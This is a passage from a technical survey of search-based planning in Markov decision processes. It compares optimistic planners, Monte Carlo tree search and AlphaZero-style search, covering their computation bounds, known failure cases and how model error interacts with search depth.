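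Leurent and Maillard's own planner solves this problem in seven expansions, or 14 model calls, by keeping one node for each state. The resulting graph merges copies of a state at any depth, while caching merges them only at the same depth, so the planner can use loops. The second expansion, of the state that Left leads to, shows that both actions there lead back to the same state with no reward. That state's upper bound U must then satisfy U = 0.9U, so it is zero, and Left is worth exactly 0.4. The remaining five expansions go through the five cells. The last cell leads to the state already known to be worthless, so Right is worth exactly 0.59.

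Leurent and Maillard prove that the same formula holds for the graph version, with a branching factor never larger than κ. In a three-state environment they construct, the factor is A−1 for the tree and 1 for the graph.

The difference also appeared in two simulations. In the first, an agent on a grid could move in four directions, and the nearest reward was more than a dozen moves away. Both planners had 5,460 model calls, exactly enough for a complete six-level tree. The tree planner searched breadth-first and stayed close to the start, while the graph planner spread evenly over the grid until it found the reward.

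In the second experiment, a boat could sail in eight directions under a randomly changing wind. Four tree-based planners, including UCT, the standard form of MCTS, reduced their loss as if the branching factor were 3.6. The graph planner reduced its loss as if the branching factor were about 1.2. At these rates, halving the loss takes the graph planner about ten times as many model calls and the tree-based planners about 30 million times as many. The theorem covers only deterministic environments, so the sailing result is evidence, but not proof, that the advantage extends to random ones.

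### When outcomes are random

With random transitions, the best second action depends on where the first one led, so a fixed list of actions can be a poor plan. A plan has to be a policy that names an action for every state that might come up. If each action has at most B possible next states, a policy branches up to B ways at every step, and the tree of all policies branches up to AB ways.

Buşoniu and Munos extend optimistic planning to this case. The upper bound of a partial policy is an average over its leaves, where each leaf counts in proportion to the probability p of reaching it. The planner finds the policy with the highest bound and expands the leaf that contributes most to the uncertainty about its value, which is the leaf with the largest

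$$\frac{p\,\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose every step of a policy has a likely outcome with probability 0.99 and an unlikely one with probability 0.01. At γ = 0.9, the unlikely outcome of the first step contributes 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. The planner therefore follows the chain of likely outcomes to a depth of 41 before it expands the unlikely one. Each expansion also improves the bounds of every other policy that passes through the same node.

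The planner needs about $(1/\epsilon)^\beta$ expansions, where β depends on the number of nodes that make a sizeable contribution to near-optimal policies. If all rewards are equal and all outcomes equally likely, β is $\ln(AB)/\ln(1/\gamma)$, as for uniform search. It falls towards $\ln A/\ln(1/\gamma)$ when one outcome of each action is nearly certain. In a deterministic environment, the planner and its guarantee reduce to those of Hren and Munos.

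Some of the proven exponents are probably too pessimistic. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step and every other transition earns nothing. With ten actions, two equally likely outcomes and γ = 0.9, Buşoniu and Munos prove an exponent of 25.5, compared with 28.4 for uniform search. They note that the planner explores only the best policy's part of the tree, which would give an exponent of 6.6, but they leave a sharper proof to later work.

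Their planner doesn't require β or a target ε as input, and it can stop at any time. But it needs a list of every possible next state with its probability, which a generative model doesn't provide.

*Optimistic planning in Markov decision processes using a generative model* (Szörényi, Kedenburg and Munos, 2014) removed that requirement. Its planner, StOP, estimates the value of a policy by averaging simulated runs. The estimate for a policy that covers d steps is uncertain because of the rewards beyond step d and the noise in the average, and StOP runs just enough simulations to make these two uncertainties about equal. In each round it finds the most promising policy for the best-looking first action and the most promising one for that action's closest rival, then extends whichever covers fewer steps. It stops when no rival action can be better by more than ε.

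StOP requires ε, the failure probability ζ and B as inputs, but not κ. It makes about $(1/\epsilon)^{2+\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\gamma)}$ model calls, where κ now counts the important nodes of near-optimal policies and can be as large as AB. The extra 2 in the exponent comes from sampling, since halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples.

StOP can nevertheless need less computation than the planner with full probabilities. Suppose every later state has only one available action, so only the first action matters. StOP then takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ calls, the same as averaging simulated runs of each first action. The planner of Buşoniu and Munos lists outcomes instead of sampling them, so with two equally likely outcomes per step at γ = 0.9, it needs about $(1/\epsilon)^{6.6}$ expansions. Its guarantee holds with certainty, while StOP's can fail with probability ζ.

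*Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2016) introduces TrailBlazer, which estimates the value of a state rather than recommending an action. To choose an action, a planner has to estimate the value of each one and compare them. TrailBlazer's search tree alternates between nodes that take a maximum over actions and nodes that average over sampled next states, and the search concentrates on states that near-optimal policies can reach. Unlike StOP, TrailBlazer also works when an action has infinitely many possible next states.

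The table compares the computation required. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2020) collects most of these exponents. The last column gives the worst case for two actions at γ = 0.9, with two possible outcomes per action in the random environments.

| Planner | Model it needs | Told in advance | Exponent of 1/ε | Worst case |
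|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, deterministic | Simulator without randomness | Nothing | $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | 6.6 |
| Optimistic, random | All next states and probabilities | Nothing | β | 13.2 |
| StOP | Simulator | ε, ζ, B | $2+\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | 15.2 |
| TrailBlazer | Simulator | ε, ζ | $\max\left(2, \ln(B\kappa)/\ln(1/\gamma)\right)$ | 13.2 |

TrailBlazer's κ lies between 1 and A, so its exponent in this example is at least 6.6, even in an easy environment. StOP's exponent is larger in the worst case but can fall to 2.

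Jonsson and colleagues prove that sparse sampling has the same worst-case exponent as StOP in environments with at most B next states, where the number of distinct nodes does not depend on how many samples the planner draws. The much faster growth in the previous section applies when every sample may be a new state. The main advantage of StOP and TrailBlazer over sparse sampling is therefore that they can exploit easy environments.

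### Planning without knowing the reward scale

All these planners rely on rewards never exceeding 1. If a planner's limit is set too low, it may permanently discard the best plan. If the limit is too high, the search spreads over more plans and can waste most of its budget. On the ledge, for instance, a planner with a limit of 10 makes more than a million expansions on plans that fall at the first step before it extends the safe plan to 44 steps, while a planner with the correct limit makes none.

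*Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by comparing only plans of the same length. The allowance for future rewards is then the same for every plan compared, so its size makes no difference. For environments without noise, the paper uses an existing method called SequOOL. At each length h = 1, 2, 3 and so on, SequOOL extends up to m/h of the plans with the highest u, where m is the budget n divided by about ln n. Its guaranteed loss is the same as that of Hren and Munos's planner, up to logarithmic factors.

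SequOOL is a beam search whose beam narrows with depth. Unlike the beam searches of Liu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, it has a proven rate. The rate holds because a larger budget makes the search both wider and deeper, and because u is the exact reward collected so far, whereas a language model's score is only an estimate. In the corridor, SequOOL with a budget of 100 expansions extends only Left plans from the fourth step on, and returns Left. It needs about 590 expansions to find the reward, while the planner that knows the limit needs 48.

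When rewards are noisy, the planner also has to choose how many times to repeat each measurement. PlaTγPOOS, the main algorithm of Bartlett and colleagues, divides its budget among searches that repeat each measurement once, twice, four times and so on, with fewer repetitions at greater depth, where discounting makes errors less important. It then measures the best plan from each search again and selects the one that scores highest. It requires the value of γ, but not the range of the rewards or of the noise.

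With substantial noise, the loss falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ if κ is at most $1/\gamma^2$, which is 1.23 at γ = 0.9. Open-loop optimistic planning (OLOP), an earlier planner for noisy rewards, achieves the same rate but has to be given both ranges. If there is no noise and κ is 1, PlaTγPOOS's loss falls exponentially, while OLOP's still falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ at best.

Bartlett and colleagues compared PlaTγPOOS with OLOP in a small environment where repeating an action earns a larger reward each time and switching earns a small fixed one. PlaTγPOOS collected more reward at all four noise levels, even though OLOP had the correct ranges. Both planners assume deterministic transitions, so this work does not replace StOP or TrailBlazer.

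### Why MCTS is more common

*From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Munos, 2014) reports that research on optimistic planning began with the success of MCTS in computer Go and aimed to supply the theoretical foundations. The resulting planners have stronger guarantees than MCTS. Jonsson and colleagues note that UCT has not been proven to need little computation, yet MCTS remains the widely used method.

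Part of the explanation is that the count of model calls leaves out some computation. With two actions and two outcomes per action, a policy that covers nine steps has 512 leaves. Extending it by one step creates $2^{512}$ new policies, one for each combination of actions at the leaves, and the basic version of StOP lists them all. Szörényi and colleagues acknowledge that this version can't run efficiently and give a repaired one in their appendix. Jonsson and colleagues still object to the memory needed to store policies.

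Experts disagree more sharply about TrailBlazer. Grill and colleagues describe it as simple to implement and computationally efficient. Leurent and Maillard call both StOP and TrailBlazer "intractable in practice" and report that TrailBlazer needs a prohibitive number of samples even in very small environments. Bartlett and colleagues attribute this to the size of its confidence bounds. The two views are compatible if each step of TrailBlazer takes little computation but the number of steps is very large. An exponent does not include constant factors, and a planner that has to certify its answer must keep sampling long after it has found the right action, as the optimistic planner does in the corridor.

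StOP and TrailBlazer also run until they reach their target for ε, whereas a robot or a chess program needs an answer when its time is up. The planner of Buşoniu and Munos can stop at any time, but few simulators provide the probabilities it needs. All of these guarantees depend on upper bounds that are never too low. A neural network's estimate of a state's value, such as the one AlphaZero uses, can be too low, so an optimistic planner that used it as a bound would lose its guarantee.

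Jonsson and colleagues designed a compromise called MDP-GapE. Like MCTS, it simulates one run at a time from the current state. It chooses the first action to separate the best one from its closest alternative, then follows the highest upper bound for the rest of the run. It stops when the remaining uncertainty about the first action is at most ε. The number of runs it needs depends on the action gaps at the root, so clearly bad first actions take few runs to eliminate. They report that it works well in experiments, but their bound on the number of runs still grows like $(AB)^{H-1}$ with the depth H.

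## What Monte Carlo tree search guarantees

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also spends most of its simulations on promising branches. An optimistic planner ranks branches by a strict upper limit on the reward they can yield, whereas MCTS ranks them by their average result so far plus a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Because averaging requires only a simulator, MCTS can be used almost anywhere, but its guarantees are weaker. The standard version finds the best action given unlimited simulations, but in some environments only 16 steps deep, it would need more simulations than any computer could ever run.

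### One simulation

The search tree starts with only the current state. Each simulation then does the following:

1. Selection: starting from the root, choose an action in each state by a fixed rule and let the simulator supply the next state, until the run reaches a state that is not in the tree.
2. Expansion: add that state to the tree.
3. Evaluation: estimate its value, for example by playing random actions from there to the end of the task.
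4. Backup: return along the path, add one to the visit count of each action taken, and include the discounted reward that followed in that action's average.

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced the best-known selection rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). It chooses the action with the largest

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}} .$$

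Here $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $C$ is a constant. The second term, the exploration bonus, shrinks when the search tries the action and grows slowly when it tries others. The rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. UCT treats each state in the tree as a separate bandit problem.

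When time runs out, Kocsis and Szepesvári's planner returns the root action with the highest average. Feldman and Domshlak (2012), in *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes*, note that other applications of UCT return the most-visited action or use a randomised rule.

In the corridor, suppose $C = 1/\sqrt{2}$, every new state starts with a value of zero, and the tree keeps one node per state and depth. Left returns 0.4 every time. Each visit to Right gets one cell further than the last, so the first five return nothing. The sixth, in simulation 19, collects the reward, but the average for Right is then only 0.59/6 ≈ 0.10. Later visits to Right all return 0.59, but because of the five zeros, the average doesn't pass 0.4 until the 16th visit, in simulation 32. If the planner had evaluated new states by random play instead, it would have preferred Right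 after only two simulations, because every sequence of moves leads through the corridor.

### Depth is an outcome

MCTS runs for a set number of simulations or a set time, and the search determines how deep the tree grows. If each simulation adds one state, 1,000 simulations build a tree of about 1,000 states. With ten actions per state and no randomness, an evenly spread search would not quite fill the first three levels, which hold 1,110 states. If one line of play keeps looking best, the same 1,000 simulations may extend it for dozens of steps and leave the other lines at depth 1 or 2. Such a tree has no single depth H to use in the truncation bound $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$.

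Most theorems assume that every simulation runs for exactly H steps, and describe what happens as the number of simulations n grows. Practical versions let the tree grow unevenly. In their experiments, Kocsis and Szepesvári ended a simulation at each state with a probability inversely proportional to the number of visits to that state, so simulations went deeper through states the search had visited often.

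### What UCT finds in the limit

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem applies to tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, with the bonus multiplied by H. According to the theorem, the error in the root's average value shrinks like $\ln n/n$, and the probability of recommending a wrong action falls to zero like a power of $1/n$. The result extends to discounted tasks if the search is cut off at a depth where the remaining rewards are small enough. The paper only sketches the proof.

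The logarithm in the bonus rules out permanent mistakes. It grows without limit, so the bonus of a neglected action eventually exceeds any lead that another action has. Kocsis and Szepesvári show that each action gets at least about $\rho \ln n$ of n visits, for some positive constant ρ. The guarantee is weak deep in the tree. If ρ is 1, a billion simulations guarantee a neglected action about 20 visits at the root, three at the next level, and one at the level below that.

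The exponent on $1/n$ can also be tiny. If the best action leads by Δ, the bound on the failure probability is proportional to $n^{-(\rho/2)(\Delta/36)^2}$. For a lead of 0.19, as in the corridor, the exponent is about 0.000014ρ. With ρ = 1, halving the bound would take about $2^{71{,}000}$ times as many simulations.

UCT usually does far better than this. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random two-player game trees, in which the total value of the moves played decides the winner. The number of simulations it needed to find the correct move grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. Alpha-beta search, the classic method for such games, improved on complete search by a similar amount.

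### A reward at the end of a chain

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed an environment where UCT does terribly. The agent has H chances to choose between Stop and Continue. Stopping at step k gives a final reward of $1 - k/H$, and continuing all H times gives 1, with no discounting. With H = 16, stopping at the first step gives 0.94, stopping at the second gives 0.88, and the reward for stopping keeps falling to 0 at the last step. The agent gets the best reward only by continuing every time.

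Until a simulation reaches the end, every average favours Stop. Stopping at step k gives $1 - k/H$, and nothing the search has found by continuing from there gives more than $1-(k+1)/H$. To reach the end, a single simulation must choose Continue at all H steps in spite of this. At each step, the bonus for Continue must therefore be at least $1/H$ larger than the bonus for Stop. Let $m_k$ be the number of earlier simulations that chose Continue at least k times in a row, so that $m_0$ counts all of them. With UCT's bonus and $C = 1/\sqrt{2}$, the condition becomes

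$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m_{k-1}}{m_k}} \ge \frac{1}{H}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{k-1} \ge \exp\left(\frac{m_k}{2H^2}\right).$$

The number of visits to each state must be exponential in the number of visits to the next. This bound is weak when $m_k$ is small, but a second bound then applies. Continue has the lower average, so the search can choose it only if it has tried it no more often than Stop. So $m_{k-1}$ must be at least twice $m_k$.

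With H = 16, the last state has had one earlier visit. Doubling this count at each step back gives at least 8,192 visits to the state after two Continues. For the two states before it, the exponential bound is larger than the doubling bound. The state after one Continue needs at least $e^{8192/512} = e^{16}$, or 8.9 million visits, and the root needs about $e^{17{,}356}$.

| Chain length H | Leaves of a complete two-action tree | Simulations UCT needs before it reaches the reward |
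|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,384 | at least 34,500 |
| 15 | 32,768 | at least 460 million |
| 16 | 65,536 | at least $10^{7{,}537}$ |

*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and confirms that the number of nested exponentials grows in proportion to H. Some worked examples in both papers do not follow from the formulas, so the table applies the corrected inequalities directly. The result assumes that the search can visit the same final state repeatedly. A planner that recognised finished branches and never re-entered them would avoid this problem.

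A planner that stops at once loses only $1/H$, so UCT is epsilon-optimal on a 16-step chain for any epsilon of 0.0625 or more, even though it has not found the best action. But halving every reward for stopping raises this loss to more than half of the best value. The required difference in bonus becomes $1/(2H)$, so the chain needs to be only a few steps longer before the number of simulations grows out of reach. On an 18-step chain of this kind, UCT needs more than $10^{51}$ simulations.

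Coquelin and Munos trace the failure to a bonus that is too small to be a true upper bound on an action's value. Among the safer versions they propose, one multiplies the bonus by a factor that grows about 2.4-fold with each remaining level of depth, and another ignores the tree and treats every leaf as a separate bandit arm. Both replace the nested exponentials with a single exponential in H, but they lose some of UCT's ability to focus early on promising branches. If half the tree contained only rewards of 1 and the other half only rewards of 0, the version with the larger bonus would still sample the halves almost evenly for a time exponential in H.

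### Repairing the proof

UCT's logarithmic bonus suits slot machines, whose payouts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a large error in the average of s such draws falls exponentially with s. Inside a search tree, an action's results depend on choices further down, which change as the search gathers more samples. Kocsis and Szepesvári allowed for this drift but argued that the probability of a large error still falls exponentially.

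Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the argument relies on an independence condition that does not hold. There may be no other way to prove that step. Earlier work had shown that the total reward from this kind of rule concentrates around its mean only polynomially fast, even in standard bandit problems.

Shah and colleagues therefore enlarge the bonus. In their version it is proportional to

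$$\frac{N(s)^{1/4}}{N(s,a)^{1/2}} .$$

Leaving out the multiplier, this bonus is 10 for an action visited once in a state with 10,000 visits, compared with 4.3 for UCT. At a million visits to the state, it is 32, compared with 5.3. The larger bonus makes the search spend more time on inferior actions. With two actions, one that is worse by 0.19 gets about 1,100 of the first 10,000 visits, compared with about 340 under UCT.

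With this bonus, a fixed depth H and deterministic transitions, they prove that the root's estimate $\hat{V}_n$ after n simulations satisfies

$$\left| \mathbb{E}[\hat{V}_n(s)] - V^*(s) \right| \le \gamma^H \varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the leaf values. As in the bound for sparse sampling, depth shrinks one term and sampling shrinks the other. A hundred times as many simulations make the second term ten times smaller.

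The $O(n^{-1/2})$ rate holds, but it gives almost no idea of how many simulations a deep search requires, because the hidden constant depends on H and can be very large. Coquelin and Munos had already considered a bonus of this form, and Orseau and Munos prove that, with a multiplier of 1, a search using it needs at least $2^{1024}$ simulations to find the reward on a 32-step chain. Until the search finds the reward, the root's estimate is too low by at least 1/32, so a bound of the form $c/\sqrt{n}$ on that error requires c to be at least $2^{507}$. Multipliers that grow with depth would avoid this, but they push the search towards trying everything equally.

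*Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2022), the journal version of the paper, extends the theorem to random transitions, provided that every possible transition has at least some fixed positive probability. It also bounds the probability of a large error, whereas the formula above covers only the average estimate. In small simulated environments with γ = 0.8 and depths of 7 and 10, the search's output approached the value that H sweeps of value iteration would give, which is the right target for a search of fixed depth but differs from $V^*$.

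Later results cover more kinds of problems but do not remove this limitation. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) also covers random transitions, and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves a polynomial rate for continuous actions, such as steering angles. In *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026) merge copies of a state that the search reaches at the same depth. They also replace the plain average in the backup with a power mean, which lies between the average and the maximum and gives more weight to better actions. The error relative to the H-step value still falls like $n^{-1/2}$.

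One variant in that paper does let the depth grow with the budget. It sets

$$H_n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln n}{2\ln(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil,$$

which makes $\gamma^H$ about $1/\sqrt{n}$. At γ = 0.9 that is 44 levels for 10,000 simulations and 66 for a million. This variant also merges copies of a state from different depths, which can bias the estimates because the copies have different numbers of steps left. Tran and colleagues prove that it converges to $V^*$ if this bias and the depth-dependent sampling error both vanish as n grows. They don't prove that both vanish in general.

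### Searching well and choosing well

A gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, so a good gambling rule soon stops pulling it. A planner's simulated rewards are "fictitious", as Feldman and Domshlak put it, so only its final recommendation matters. The value lost by following that recommendation is the simple regret, also called the action gap at the root.

For a single row of slot machines, pulling them all equally often is better for simple regret than the UCT rule. With equal pulls, every machine gets a fixed share of the $n$ pulls, so the probability of recommending the wrong one falls exponentially with $n$. The UCT rule gives a bad machine only about $\ln n$ pulls, so this probability falls exponentially only in $\ln n$, which makes it a power of $1/n$. For two machines whose payouts lie between 0 and 1 and differ by 0.19 on average, the standard bounds on the probability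 of error after 10,000 pulls are near $10^{-78}$ for equal pulls and $10^{-10}$ for the UCT rule. Both are negligible in practice, so the faster rate matters mainly when the difference in average payout is much smaller.

Equal sampling can fail in a tree, however long the search runs. Suppose Left is worth 0.6, while Right leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0. A search that samples every action equally and averages the results values Right at 0.5, so it recommends Left even though the best choice after Right earns 1. At the state below Right, the search must keep trying every action to find the best one, but it should sample only the best one to give the parent an accurate value. UCT uses the same simulations for both purposes, so it has to compromise between them.

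The journal version, Feldman and Domshlak (2014), separates them in an algorithm called BRUE, short for "best recommendation with uniform exploration". Each simulation first runs from the root to depth H, choosing actions uniformly at random, to determine which actions to update. For each of these actions, BRUE then generates a new run from the next state, using the actions that currently have the highest averages and drawing transitions from the frequencies recorded so far. The reward from this new run goes into the action's average. In the example, once BRUE has tried both options below Right, every new estimate of Right is 1, so its average rises above 0.6.

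Feldman and Domshlak prove that BRUE's simple regret falls exponentially with the number of simulations, at most like $e^{-bn}$ times a constant. With K actions per state, B possible outcomes per action and a lead of Δ for the best root action,

$$b = \frac{\Delta^2}{9K^2\,(196BK)^{H-1}\,H^2}.$$

For two actions, deterministic transitions, six steps and a lead of 0.19, b is about $3 \times 10^{-18}$, and halving the bound takes around $2 \times 10^{17}$ simulations. Building the complete tree takes 126 model calls. Feldman and Domshlak acknowledge that simplifications in the proof inflate the constants, and that 196 could be much smaller. Even with smaller constants, the number of simulations needed before the bound becomes informative grows exponentially with H. This growth is similar to that of sparse sampling and far slower than UCT's nested exponentials.

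A variant called BRUE(α) averages only the most recent fraction α of the results, because early results reflect poor choices deeper in the tree. In the corridor, this would have removed the five zeros that lowered Right's average.

In their position paper *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for online planning. UCT is still the usual starting point, including for searches that use neural networks.

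### Adding a learned policy and value

AlphaZero and its successors change two steps of the simulation. In the evaluation step, a neural network estimates the value of the new state. In the selection step, a learned policy assigns a probability P(a) to each action before the search has tried any of them, and the search chooses the action with the largest

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

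The search tries an action late if the network gives it a low probability. Suppose c = 2, P(a) = 0.001, and the action's initial estimate is 0.19 below that of the leading action. The search first tries the action after about 9,000 visits to the state, so a search of 100 simulations will miss it even if it is the best action.

Orseau and Munos show that this rule also fails on the chain when the network gives both actions equal probability and the values are plain averages of rewards. With c = 4, a 20-step chain takes at least $2^{256}$ simulations, or about $10^{77}$. The difficulty would disappear if the network strongly favoured Continue and get worse if it favoured Stop.

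*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) gives a useful way to think about the balance between network and search. It shows that the visit counts in AlphaZero approximate the solution of an optimisation problem. In the form used by *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), the solution is the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat{Q}(s,a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s)}}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi),$$

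where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from the network's policy P. The penalty for disagreeing with the network shrinks as the simulations accumulate.

Suppose the network gives Left a probability of 99% at the start of the corridor, while the search has the exact values, 0.40 for Left and 0.59 for Right. With c = 1, the solution gives Right a probability of 4% after 16 simulations, 48% after 100 and 95% after 10,000. A search with few simulations therefore mostly reproduces the network's probabilities, even when its value estimates are exact.

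A small search can even do worse than the network alone. Suppose the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. An agent that samples from the network's policy earns 0.25 on average. A search with two simulations tries the first two actions, finds nothing, and recommends one of them, for a value of 0. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, identify this failure and propose a remedy in two planners, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero. (MuZero is a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment.)

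Their method scores each action by adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the action's probability. The action with the highest score is then an exact random draw from the network's policy. The planner tries the few actions with the highest scores, adds to each score a term that increases with the action's estimated value, and recommends the action with the highest total. Another action can replace the original draw only if its estimated value is higher. So if the estimates are exact, the recommendation is on average at least as good as the network's policy, even with two simulations. In the example, it earns between 0.25 and 0.55, depending on how heavily the planner weights the values.

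This guarantee compares the planner with its own network, so it does not limit how far the planner can be from the optimal policy. A slightly improved version of a poor policy can still be poor. The guarantee also depends on accurate values for the actions the planner tries, and in practice these come from a neural network.

The usual hope is that repeated improvement closes the distance, as the network learns from the search and then makes the next search better. Shah and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but with a simple method that averages the values of nearby states in place of the neural network. For states described by d numbers, their method reaches an accuracy of ε with about $(1/\varepsilon)^{4+d}$ samples. No method can do better than about $(1/\varepsilon)^{2+d}$ in the worst case. With ten numbers and ε = 0.1, that is $10^{14}$ samples against a minimum of $10^{12}$, ignoring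 constants and logarithms.

For planners closer to the original AlphaZero, Shah and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Jiang and others, which derives its results from the assumption that the search and the networks are accurate enough. Shah and colleagues' own formula has a similar gap when a neural network supplies the leaf values, because it needs $\varepsilon_0$, the network's largest error in any state. Nobody can measure that error for a game with more positions than a computer could list.

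### When the claim is correct

MCTS with a fixed depth can come within any chosen epsilon of the optimal policy if the depth is chosen first and the number of simulations is then made large enough for that depth and environment. With zero leaf values and γ = 0.9, an exact search needs 44 levels to guarantee a value gap of 0.1, so MCTS needs a few more to leave room for sampling error. The theorems guarantee that a large enough number of simulations exists, but their constants depend on features of the environment that are usually unknown, such as the difference in value between the best action and the next best.

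The claim does not hold in the reverse order. With two actions per state and a fixed budget of 1,000 simulations, an evenly spread search of depth 44 visits most states below the tenth level at most once. Adding more levels then barely reduces the truncation error and leaves each estimate based on one or two runs.

The claim also holds only if the selection rule keeps trying every action. UCT and the version with the larger bonus both do this. The MCTS procedure in Liu and colleagues' appendix, which has no exploration bonus, does not meet this condition. A search over a language model's proposals also fails to meet it if the model never proposes the right step.

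Finally, these theorems bound the loss from one decision, but an agent that replans at every step needs a tighter guarantee. Sparse sampling bounds the loss of the whole policy in all environments at once, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. The theorems for UCT cover one environment at a time. At the 16 to 128 rollouts that Wei and colleagues list as typical for language models, neither kind of theorem gives a useful bound, and the quality of the answer depends mostly on the model's own proposals and scores.

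## Why looking further can make decisions worse

Suppose the agent in the corridor plans with a model that is wrong about one step. In the model, cell 4 always leads to cell 5, but in the real corridor half of all attempts at that step lead to a dead end with no reward. Right is then worth only 0.30 at the start, less than the 0.40 for Left. A planner that looks up to five steps ahead correctly takes Left. A planner that looks six steps ahead finds the reward of 1 in its model, values Right at 0.59 and takes it, which yields about 0.1 less than Left on average.

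The planner optimises for its estimate of $\theta$, but the agent's reward depends on the true $\theta$. Even with a perfect model, looking further ahead can occasionally make a decision worse, though the upper bound on the loss still shrinks with every step. With a wrong model, the bound itself can grow with depth.

### Truncation error plus model error

Suppose a planner simulates H steps with zero leaf values, then carries out its whole plan, which can name an action for every state that might come up. It knows the rewards exactly, but its transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Let $e$ be the largest error in total variation, the biggest gap between the model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. If the model gives a move a 99% chance of success and the move always succeeds, $e$ is 0.01.

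As with a perfect model, the truncation error is at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$.

We can find the model error by comparing what one fixed plan earns in the model with what it earns in the environment. The two totals differ only because the transitions differ, so the gap is a sum of separate errors, one for each transition. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) splits a difference in value the same way. After the h-th transition, the plan has H−h steps left, which can earn between 0 and $(1-\gamma^{H-h})/(1-\gamma)$. An error of $e$ in the transition probabilities shifts the expected earnings from those steps by at most $e$ times that maximum, and discounting multiplies the result by $\gamma^h$. The H-th transition doesn't matter, because the plan collects nothing after it.

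The planner can lose this amount twice, since the model may underrate the best plan and overrate the one the planner picks. The total loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} + 2e\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\frac{1-\gamma^{H-h}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Now add one step of depth. The truncation error falls by $\gamma^H$. In the sum, each of the H−1 existing transitions has one more step of reward to get wrong, which adds $\gamma^h \times \gamma^{H-h} = \gamma^H$, and the newly relevant transition adds another $\gamma^H$. The model error therefore rises by $2eH\gamma^H$, and the net change is

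$$\gamma^H\,(2eH - 1).$$

Another step improves the bound while H is below $1/(2e)$. The best depth is about five steps for an error of 10%, 50 for 1% and 500 for 0.1%. The discount factor doesn't change the best depth, because it multiplies the gain and the loss from an extra step equally. It does affect how much the choice of depth matters, as the table shows for an error of 1%.

| Depth | Truncation error, γ = 0.99 | Model error, γ = 0.99 | Total, γ = 0.99 | Total, γ = 0.9 |
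|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 | 0.8 | 91.3 | 3.96 |
| 20 | 81.8 | 3.3 | 85.1 | 2.31 |
| 50 | 60.5 | 17.7 | 78.2 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 52.3 | 88.9 | 1.80 |
| 200 | 13.4 | 117.9 | 131.3 | 1.80 |

At γ = 0.9, the bound barely changes after 50 steps, because discounting gives later steps almost no weight. At γ = 0.99, it rises steeply and at depth 200 exceeds 100, the most any agent could lose. Even at the best depth, a 1% error gives a bound of 78.

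An agent that replans at every step has a different guarantee. Its policy is within $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ of the best policy for the model, and moving from the model to the real environment adds at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the loss at any search depth. At γ = 0.9 and an error of 1%, this added loss is at most 1.8. Searching deeper never worsens the bound but cannot bring it below 1.8.

Both formulas give an upper bound on the loss, and the depth that minimises the bound may not minimise the loss. With an error of 20%, the bound for carrying out a plan is smallest at depth 3, where the planner takes Left in the original corridor and loses 0.19. Two models can have the same 20% error, as the bound measures it, and lead to different choices. If the model wrongly gives each move a 20% chance of ending in a dead end, the estimate for Right never exceeds 0.19, so the planner takes Left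 at every depth. If it instead gives each move a 20% chance of jumping ahead two cells, the planner correctly takes Right from depth 6 onwards.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) divides the state into relevant features, which affect rewards, and irrelevant features, which don't. It proves that two models lead to the same plans if they agree on the relevant features. In its simulations, two models had almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded 97% of the time with the model whose noise was all in irrelevant features, but only 37% of the time with the model whose noise was mostly in relevant features.

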